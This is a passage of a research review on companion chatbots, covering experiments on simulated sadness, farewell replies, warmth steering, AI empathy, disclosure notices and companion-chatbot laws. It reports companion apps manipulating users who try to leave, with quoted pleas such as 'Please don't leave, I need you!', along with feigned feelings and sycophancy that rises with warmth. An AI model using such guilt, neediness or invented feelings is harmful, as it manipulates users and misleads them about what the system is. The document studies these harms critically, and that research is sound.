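In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 adults work with a chatbot on the dull task of labelling 20 pictures of buses, cats, owls and fruit. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 pictures and the wrong one for the other eight. It then apologised and gave a scripted explanation citing dust, poor cooling and long hours, which can affect a computer but also suggest poor working conditions for a person.

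All participants knew that their partner was an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of eight versions, which covered every combination of three features. The partner was either "Jamie", with a cartoon silhouette of a person as its profile picture, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness, self-blame and helplessness or stated the facts, and it either used emojis or did not.

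Expressed emotion made people somewhat more willing to help the chatbot, for example by correcting a wrong label. Their willingness averaged 4.11 on a five-point scale with the emotional versions and 3.76 with the factual ones. They also wrote more comforting messages to the emotional versions. Both effects were small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in willingness to help and 5% of the variation in comforting. The effect on sympathy was larger. Ratings of feelings such as compassion and tenderness rose from 3.26 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale.

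People comforted Jamie more than AI-Bot-002, but they were not significantly more willing to help Jamie overall. In the researchers' statistical model, the human identity made people more willing to help only indirectly, by increasing their compassion. Emojis led people to offer more comfort but did not significantly increase empathy, so people may have responded to a sad face more or less automatically.

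The evidence that the wording worked through empathy is weaker than the evidence that it had an effect. Li and colleagues randomised the wording but not empathy, which they measured after the conversation. Someone who has just sent Jamie four consoling messages may report more compassion because they sent them.

The participants' explanations resemble those of Replika users who feel they must look after their companions. One wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." Another knew that the chatbot couldn't feel emotions but wanted to make it feel better anyway. The experiment suggests that a chatbot's expressed sadness can produce this concern within about 20 minutes, even in people who have no history with it. It doesn't show that they felt responsible for the chatbot afterwards. Saying that you would correct a label also requires no sacrifice, whereas a user who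 stays up to keep Callum company loses sleep.

Based on their result, Li and colleagues suggest that a companion chatbot could express sadness so that users get the satisfaction of comforting it, though they also warn about overreliance and excessive disclosure. Bakir and McStay's rule against feigned mental states would forbid that design. A user might well feel better after comforting Callum, but the company would have given them a false reason to do it.

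### When the user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those on Flourish, a wellness app. Among the longest conversations, more than half included a farewell. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave and gives the software a chance to respond.

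To see how companion apps use that chance, the researchers sent 200 farewells to each of six apps, compared with one per app in the walkthrough by Rauh and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people coded the replies and found emotional manipulation in 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none on Flourish.

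Only some of these replies expressed guilt or neediness. On the five apps, the companion suggested that leaving would hurt it after about 8% of all farewells, and complained that the user was going too soon after about 13%. Some replies fell into more than one category, so at most about a fifth of farewells drew either of these responses. In the rest of the manipulative replies, the companion pressed the user for an answer, hinted at something they would miss, tried to restrain them or ignored the farewell.

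On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters that appeared on the screen. A creator who wrote a possessive boyfriend may therefore be partly responsible for some of the possessive replies. The researchers describe the replies as tactics of the apps, but they say that researchers still need to find out whether such replies come from training, developers' instructions or some other source. They didn't compare the replies with the characters' definitions.

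They then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults each talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot running on GPT-4, and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six fixed replies, chosen at random. People could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The last column gives Cohen's d, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

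| Jessie's reply | Average time after the reply | Average messages after the reply | Effect on messages (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 | Comparison |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Objects that they were just getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.67 |
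| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.31 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the polite one did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", comes from the reply that hinted at one more thing, which works through curiosity. Callum's goodnight is more like the reply in which Jessie appears to need the user, which added only about 26 seconds on average.

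Part of the increase may have little to do with emotional pressure, because the polite reply closed the conversation while each of the others gave people something to answer. If Jessie had also asked some people a harmless question, such as what they were doing tomorrow, the researchers could have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of having something to answer.

Most people who wrote again after saying goodbye still wanted to leave. In 75.4% of the 250 such conversations the researchers read, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8% the person was polite about it. One participant offered to come back after eight that evening when the chatbot, Jessie, described grabbing their arm.

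Others were annoyed, and 32.6% of the people who replied to the grabbed-arm message reacted negatively, as did 20.8% of those who replied to the plea of need. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words but not why they stayed longer, which suggests they stopped to tell Jessie off before leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of these increases.

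The lack of an effect through guilt is weak evidence about long relationships. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that 15 minutes with a stranger would make people feel guilty. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, talking for 15 minutes rather than five made no difference, but the researchers used only the hint about one more thing. People who have talked with a Replika for two years might respond quite differently to being needed.

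In the final experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a farewell and a reply. Compared with a neutral reply, the plea of need raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale and made them more inclined to criticise the app to others. The hint about one more thing had neither effect, although it had kept people chatting longest. A company that relied on complaints to find its most manipulative replies would probably miss that one.

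These people were judging an invented app, not a companion they had chosen. Someone who searched Character.AI for a possessive boyfriend might like the line that made others want to quit. After the earlier experiment with Jessie, though, a participant wrote on Reddit that the farewell reminded them of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left, even though the exchange was fictional.

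### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

A single reply can delay someone from leaving a chat, but attachment takes longer to form. For a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

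The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The team trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers, which points from formal replies towards replies that seek a relationship. Adding the vector to the model's own numbers makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. Users can't easily undo the change. When a simulated user asked for a different manner mid-chat, a steered model kept the same manner, whereas models that had only written instructions often switched to the one requested.

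The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model by adding or subtracting different amounts. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had life experiences, confided in the user and signalled that they cared about the relationship. Participants were randomly assigned a version, a topic (personal matters or British politics) and a chatbot with or without access to earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

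| Outcome, on scales from 0 to 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feels sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feels connected to the chatbot and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sees the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Says AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Believes AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Finds the chatbot helpful | +0.2, not statistically significant |

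The first row shows the trial's measure of separation distress. The six-point difference is modest, and the participants were ordinary adults who had joined a paid study, not people seeking a companion. Distress increased in every group over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. It increased faster among those using the relationship-seeking versions.

Over the same period, the relationship-seeking versions' lead over the colder ones in ratings of how engaging they were shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues compare this with a pattern from research on addiction, in which people go on wanting something that they like less and less. They classified 23.0% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimate that for every 23 people who talk to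 a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more will develop it. This classification isn't a diagnosis, since the measure of "wanting" was a single weekly question about sadness.

More warmth didn't always mean more attachment. Separation distress was highest with the moderately relationship-seeking version and lower with the most intense one. The researchers suggest that excessive displays of emotion or claims of lived experience may put people off, which fits the irritation that Jessie's neediness caused. The risk therefore isn't limited to characters who plead and sob. A restrained Callum who occasionally mentions that he enjoyed yesterday's chat might create a stronger attachment.

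The trial found no clear effect of warmth on well-being in either direction. After a month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots had the same emotional health as people with colder ones. Their social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, was only 0.04 standard deviations better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their mood was slightly better straight after a conversation, but this benefit faded.

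People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The personal conversations may not have hurt them, though. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, they were no worse off, while the politics group was better off. This comparison is only suggestive, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

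### What a warmer chatbot leads people to believe

Dishonest anthropomorphism, by definition, involves false beliefs, and the trial has some of the most direct evidence on them. Most participants still thought at the end that AI wasn't truly conscious. But four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, which talked as if it had feelings, moved them about five points towards thinking that it was conscious, or that it had emotions and could feel pleasure or pain. They shifted without learning anything new about how the model worked. A single session had no detectable effect a month later.

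A belief about memory is easier to check, because half of the participants had a chatbot with no access to earlier conversations. Among them, those with the relationship-seeking versions gave ratings 13.2 points higher for how well the chatbot seemed to remember them, apparently because they mistook warmth for memory. A user who feels that Callum knows them may be making the same mistake if the platform has passed very little of last month's conversation to the model.

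These effects can't be traced to any one part of the treatment. The relationship-seeking versions differed from the colder ones in humour, friendliness and confiding as well as in simulated emotion and invented experiences. They probably also agreed with users more. In separate tests, the model's score for telling users what they wanted to hear rose from 36.9% at a very cold setting to 88.6% at a very warm one. Both settings were slightly beyond the range used in the trial. People may have missed the chatbot because it claimed to care about them, or because it was funny and took their side.

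### Sympathy from a person or a machine

Other experiments keep the words much the same and vary what people know about who wrote them. Readers who don't know the source usually prefer short sympathetic replies written by AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis that found an advantage of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.55). They also cite several experiments in which people felt less empathy from a reply, and were less satisfied with it, when it was labelled as written by AI rather than by a human.

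When a reply is labeled as AI, people know that no friend is worried about them, so the same words comfort them less. Rating the reply lower because of its label is therefore not necessarily prejudice. On this reading, people credit a character that hides its artificial nature with concern that nobody feels.

In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 live online conversations between a person and a chatbot with 59 between two people, all about news articles. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, with instructions to act like a highly empathetic person. On average, people rated the chatbots 4.04 out of 7 for empathy and human partners 5.42. The gap was smallest for understanding another person's point of view and larger for sharing their emotions. But people felt equally close to both kinds of partner.

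Yet they rated the chatbot conversations higher for quality. The chatbot's advantage was roughly a point or more on a five-point scale when people saw little empathy in their partner, and it shrank as they saw more. The quality ratings come only from the later of the two datasets, which contains 25 conversations between people. The result is still a reason not to treat a pleasant chat as evidence that someone felt cared for.

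Liu and colleagues compared chatbots with people but did not run a randomised test of empathic wording. The chatbots and people wrote different things, and the chatbots' lines began with "Bot:", so either the wording or the label could explain the chatbots' lower ratings. The main question was also whether the partner had "genuine empathy", and a person might give any machine a low rating for that, however kind its replies. The researchers tried to separate the effects of wording and label by having GPT-4o rate the conversations without telling it which speakers were chatbots. It also rated the chatbots lower. But a simpler model that scored only word choice found no difference, so it is still unclear whether the wording or the label explains people's lower ratings.

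### People who wanted a machine, and people who didn't

Shi and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such mixed results. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of the choice, for five minutes of text chat. Both the chatbots and the strangers had instructions to be supportive, and participants knew which they were talking to. The final analysis covers 944 people who shared an experience, in two experiments that used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6.

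AI did better than the human strangers mainly among people who had wanted AI. Those who got it rated its empathy 0.72 points higher, and their satisfaction 1.22 points higher, than similar people who got a human instead. People who had wanted a human but got AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who got a human, but they didn't find it more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether people had wanted AI or a human, so the preference changed how people received the replies, apparently without changing the replies themselves.

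Character.AI users have chosen their characters, so they may value a character's sympathy more than a random sample of adults would. It is therefore risky to apply the results from Jessie or the British trial to them. They may enjoy Callum's devotion more, but they may also be harmed more when it turns into a demand.

Before the conversations, people on average expected AI to keep their secrets better than a human listener would. The difference was small (d = 0.17), and people who preferred a human expected the opposite. But those who had picked AI were much more confident that it would keep their secrets, and they are the people most like a companion app's users. Callum's line "This stays between us" confirms a belief that many of these users already hold.

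Talking with AI for five minutes made people more likely to choose it for their next emotional conversation. Of those who had talked with AI, 70.1% said they would choose it over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

To test whether such changes last, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day trial in which 981 people were asked to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences moved away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare them with people who didn't. Stating a preference for AI also falls well short of seeing friends less, though it could be a first step.

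### The trial that Callum's case needs

None of these experiments tested a character's claim of feeling or need on its own. Jessie's plea combined a claim of need with a request to stay, and the British trial combined claims of feeling with jokes and flattery. A more precise experiment would give two groups the same character and change only the claim. Callum might write "Goodnight. I hope you sleep after the day you've had" to one group and "Goodnight. I'll lie awake missing you" to the other. Both lines are kind, but only the second reports a feeling. A third group could receive the second line with "until you come back" added, to measure the effect of the implied request.

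Future experiments should let participants choose from characters that other users have written. In the experiments on replies and warmth, the researchers wrote or steered the chatbot, so the results don't show how the same line affects someone who chose to talk to a lonely character. It would also help to ask participants both during the chat and afterwards whether they regard the conversation as a story, because their beliefs may differ.

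The outcomes measured would have to include participants' lives outside the app. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social connections, and Shi and colleagues asked whom people would rather talk to, but neither team measured quarrels with parents or partners, the harm that J.F.'s family alleged. A daily diary could record arguments, broken plans and bedtimes. If a partner or flatmate agreed to keep one too, researchers would have a second account of the same events.

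Teenagers are the hardest group to study. The experiments on goodbyes and the British trial recruited adults, and De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a priority for future work. Researchers couldn't ethically expose teenagers to pleas to keep chatting just to find out who stays up. But a company whose characters already plead with teenagers could remove the pleas for a randomly chosen half of those users and compare how the two groups sleep. Nobody would face more pressure than before, and if the pleas proved harmful, the company could remove them for the other half too.

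## Warnings, design limits and laws

Lawmakers most often respond to human-like companions by requiring a notice that the chatbot isn't a person. A notice is easy to add and doesn't change the story. It should help if people become attached because they forget they are talking to software, but most users seem to remember that they are.

### Notices and what users already know

Character.AI told Pluribus News that it already did much of what New York's law on companions requires, such as telling users in a disclaimer that characters are fiction.

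In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels on 1,500 British adults, who each chatted briefly with a bot that argued for a government policy. One randomly chosen group saw no label. Another saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim.

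People moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and only 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the bot or how manipulative they found it. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But 98–99% of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly recalled seeing one.

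This bot argued about politics for a few minutes and didn't claim to love anyone, so the result may not hold for Callum. Still, people who choose a character on Character.AI have even less need to be told that it is a chatbot. The third group's result suggests that a notice such as "This character's creator wrote him to hate goodbyes" would be more useful. It would explain why Callum pleads, but the platform would have to reveal part of a definition that creators can currently hide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade with repetition and that a company could be dishonest about the purpose it discloses. People who saw the instructions also rated the bot about five points colder, which a company selling companionship would probably not want.

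Some people don't know, or forget, that they are talking to a chatbot. Karen Shen, a researcher quoted in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), says chatbots are so convincing that some users don't know the bots aren't real. Her team thinks reminders within the chat could help. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* describes a study in which chatbots texted people to encourage them to walk more. The researchers told every participant about the chatbot, yet some later reported thinking they had been texting a real person. Those people might have benefited from a reminder.

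Even a reminder that works may correct the wrong belief, because people can know that a system is artificial and still believe there is a sentient mind behind it (Public Citizen, *Chatbots Are Not People*, 2023). A user who thinks Callum is a lonely machine would learn nothing from a notice that he isn't human. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) prefer a North Carolina proposal that would also require companions to disclose that they aren't sentient and don't experience emotions like love. This disclosure would at least contradict the goodnight, but the British experiment didn't test it, and DeVrio and colleagues' work on human-like language suggests that denials of feeling can backfire.

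### When a reminder might hurt

Linnea Laestadius, who studied emotional dependence on Replika, and Celeste Campos-Castillo think that reminding users they're talking to a chatbot could harm some of them. In an opinion paper of February 2026, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding makes people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers fear that, in the most extreme cases, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the character.

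Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base this on research into attachment and didn't test any reminders themselves. Experts also disagree. A health advisory from the American Psychological Association encourages developers to build in regular reminders, and The State News (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are concerned about it.

Sources also disagree about when reminders should appear. The two researchers expect reminders to do less harm when a conversation isn't emotionally intense. By contrast, Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) recommends a notification when a conversation shifts from help with a task to emotional support. A platform could settle much of this disagreement by randomly varying when adult users see the reminder and asking them afterwards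 how lonely they feel.

### Comfort without claims of feeling

A company can try to prevent its characters' false claims rather than contradict them. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, argues that a companion can support someone without saying "I also feel that way sometimes". Suppose a user tells Callum she has failed her driving test for the third time. He could answer, "I cried for a week when I failed mine," or he could answer, "Three times is rough, after all that practice. Do you want to go over it, or talk about something else?" The second reply still emulates empathy, but it doesn't invent a past or a feeling for Callum.

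Google says it has safeguards that prevent its chatbot from expressing personal needs or acting as a companion when the user is a minor, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The commission adds that the public has little information about how well companies' voluntary safeguards work.

Removing every human-like expression would be very difficult. In the study *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), people rewrote chatbot replies to make them less human-like. In about 80% of the sample replies, at least one participant found human-like behaviour. Even "I'm sorry" conveys an emotion, empathy for the user and a sense of self, so an editor who removes one of these may leave the others. A ban on claims to a body, a profession or suffering would be much easier to apply. Raters in Ibrahim and colleagues' study agreed far more often about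 an invented personal history than about empathy.

Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, object that human likeness is what makes a companion useful, and that people will attribute human qualities to it whatever the designer does. They presume that benefits and harms both increase with human likeness. The British trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because extra warmth brought no clear gain in well-being. A company might therefore be able to remove some false claims without losing much benefit, although the trial didn't test that change on its own.

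### Where a character might step out of role

Applied strictly, such limits would ruin Callum as fiction, because he couldn't live above a cinema, be 26 or hate goodbyes. The Virginia commission suggests a compromise in which chatbots avoid emulated empathy and personal pronouns by default, but users with an account can switch to a more intimate version. That would protect someone who opens a general assistant for help with a letter and drifts into a friendship. It would offer less protection on Character.AI, where anyone who picks a romance would presumably switch to the intimate version at once.

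Another approach is to let the character make false claims within the story but limit what he does when the user's real life is at stake. He can often stay in the role while doing this. For example, when the user says goodnight, Callum could answer, "Sleep well. I'll lock up downstairs." He still has a home and a task in the story, but the user can go to bed without feeling guilty.

Other moments require a clear break from the story. If a user sincerely asks whether Callum is human, he should say that he is an AI, as Gausen and colleagues propose. Frei and Sparzynski note that Utah already has a similar rule for mental health chatbots. If a user asks a psychiatrist character about stopping a real drug, the character should say that it has no licence and can't advise on it. If a user appears suicidal, the platform should stop the story and offer help in a visibly different format, so that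 the user doesn't mistake the message for dialogue.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern about reminders also applies here. A user in distress who suddenly loses Callum and gets only a phone number may feel abandoned, so the message giving the number should also acknowledge what the user has just said.

### Controls on creators' texts

A platform can also screen what creators write before other users see it. Claims of professional credentials are the easiest to start with, though the therapist characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested had got past Character.AI's existing rules. Screening profiles wouldn't catch every false credential, because a model can invent some that no creator wrote.

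Words like "clingy" and "possessive" are harder to police. Banning them would remove many popular romance characters, and creators would soon find synonyms. The platform could instead add an instruction to every character definition telling the model not to plead with users who want to leave. Diep's experiment with professional personas suggests this might partly work, since one specific sentence about honesty had a far larger effect than a general appeal. Nobody has published a comparable test of how characters respond when users say goodbye.

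### Character.AI's ban for minors

In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. JCOTS calls this a total ban and reports that minors' accounts now run on a separate, more cautious model, with filters that block violence, mature themes and sexually suggestive content. If the system correctly identifies a teenager as under 18, the ban prevents an evening spent chatting alone with Callum far more reliably than a notice could. It also ends the story-writing that many teenagers did there without coming to harm.

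To enforce the ban, however, Character.AI has to know which users are under 18. The commission warns that many age checks are easy to get around and that stricter ones may mean collecting more data about children. Age is also a crude measure of maturity. Teenagers can use other chatbots instead. In a 2025 Pew survey that the commission cites, 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT. The commission gives no figures on whether the ban improved anyone's sleep, mood or friendships. Character.AI adopted the ban voluntarily, so a new owner could try to relax it where the law allows.

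### A voluntary standard for AI partners

Companies that want detailed advice can use IEEE 7014.1-2026, a recommended practice that IEEE (2026) approved on 12 February. It covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI products marketed as companions, personal AIs, co-pilots, agents or assistants, so it applies to both ChatGPT and Replika if their makers market them this way. A platform that advertises interactive stories might argue that it isn't covered because it isn't selling any of these.

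Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* describes a standard that about 70 people worked on under Andrew McStay. Its 29 recommendations apply from a product's first concept to its withdrawal. On deception, they ask companies to be open about a system's nature and limits, and not to deceptively imitate real or living people, overstate what the system understands, or blur the difference between performing care and feeling it. Callum's goodnight blurs that difference, and a character based on a K-pop singer might count as a deceptive imitation of a living person.

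The working group accepted some pretence. *When is Deception OK?* (Bakir, Bennet and colleagues, 2024) discusses contexts in which deception is acceptable or even beneficial, and Bakir and McStay defended playful uses in the white paper they wrote alongside the standard. This position allows for a romance with Callum, but a company could also use it to excuse almost anything as play.

A company can ignore the standard without penalty. Emotional AI Lab hopes that regulators and courts will cite it as evidence of what counts as reasonable design, which would give it some indirect force. McStay himself argues that a voluntary standard needs regulation alongside it. The Virginia commission takes a similar view because it found that social media companies' voluntary commitments had been largely ineffective.

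### What the laws cover

The main laws on companion chatbots in California, New York and the European Union mostly cover disclosure and, in the two states, suicide prevention. None of them forbids a character from telling an adult that it loves them. The table compares these laws with a New York bill that would go much further.

| Rule | Start date | Does it limit claims of feeling? | Does it reach user-written characters? |
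|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | No | Yes, if the character fits the definition of a companion |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes, through the platform's operator |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | No | Through the provider, but perhaps not where the AI is obvious |
| New York Senate bill 9051-B | 1 January 2027, as proposed | Yes, for minors | Yes, through the company that provides the chatbot |

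*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. Users must receive it when an interaction begins and at least every three hours if they continue, but they need not receive the opening notice more than once a day. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and the next begins.

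Under New York State's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), a chatbot counts as a companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personal dialogue. A gloomy character who never asks how the user feels might fall outside the law. The same section defines an operator as anyone who "operates for or provides" a companion to a user. That clearly covers the company running the chatbot, and a lawyer could try to stretch it to cover someone who publishes a character. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users can't sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

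The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) mentions "anthropomorphic features" in its definition of a companion chatbot but doesn't restrict them. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

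These duties fall on whoever makes the platform available, so they apply even though a stranger wrote Callum. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* criticises the law for focusing on companion platforms, because most people who get emotional support from AI get it elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonable person. Frei and Sparzynski think the duty might not apply when people create their own companions on Character.AI, since they obviously know what they have made. The argument is weaker for a stranger who comes across Callum later, but a company could still claim that the nature of the site makes it obvious that he is an AI. Teo and colleagues argue more generally that the Act is poorly suited to companions because the harm develops over the course of a relationship.

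China has rules on anthropomorphism too, according to Emotional AI Lab, which doesn't describe what they require.

The New York State Senate bill *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) is the only one of these measures aimed directly at claims of feeling. It would bar companies from giving minors a chatbot whose output suggests it is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or feels human emotions. It would also bar emotional appeals and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Callum's goodnight would be illegal for a fifteen-year-old user. A cheerful ship's cook who gives sailing lessons would be illegal too, because the bill makes no exception for fiction that the user has chosen and understands.

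A law of this kind might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. The Virginia commission notes an unresolved debate about whether chatbot output is protected speech and whether users have a right to receive it. The commission recommends regulating design features rather than content, partly for practical reasons. A rule that users must be able to leave without manipulation would apply to both pop-ups and characters that plead with them to stay, but Callum could still say he was lonely in the middle of a scene.

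Other states have moved quickly, and governors had signed 16 chatbot bills by the end of July 2026. Many of the state proposals restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals. Congress had passed no chatbot law by then, though the House had passed one bill with disclosure rules. Another bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from AI companions and forbid any chatbot to claim to be human.

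### Regulators and attorneys general

US officials have also used older laws against unlicensed practice and deceptive trade, and JCOTS lists the main actions. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misled people by marketing chatbots as mental health tools. That month, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered several companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to young users.

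Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". Florida sued OpenAI in June, claiming that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led people to believe the chatbot had clinical expertise.

Three of these actions concern false expertise or mental health marketing, which officials can check more easily than a chatbot's claim to have feelings. The Pennsylvania case is especially relevant to Character.AI because users normally write its characters. If a user gave Emilie her title, the case could help show whether a company is responsible for a credential that a user supplied.

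### Acting on incomplete evidence

The Virginia commission cautions that there is little evidence that chatbots' design features cause emotional harm at the population level. Many studies are small or short, companies keep changing their products, and researchers can rarely rule out other causes. An experiment showing that a chatbot's plea briefly delays a user's departure can't establish how many people would be less lonely if a legislature banned such pleas.

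The commission still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because companies hold much of the information that researchers need. It proposes that chatbot providers file risk assessments and report harmful incidents, and that it review the results after a year. This is sensible for remedies nobody has properly tested, but lawmakers won't be able to tell from incident reports alone whether a rule worked. If reports of distress doubled, the rule might have failed, or people might have learned where to complain. Lawmakers would learn more if they also required companies to introduce a change for some adult users before others and let independent researchers compare the two groups.
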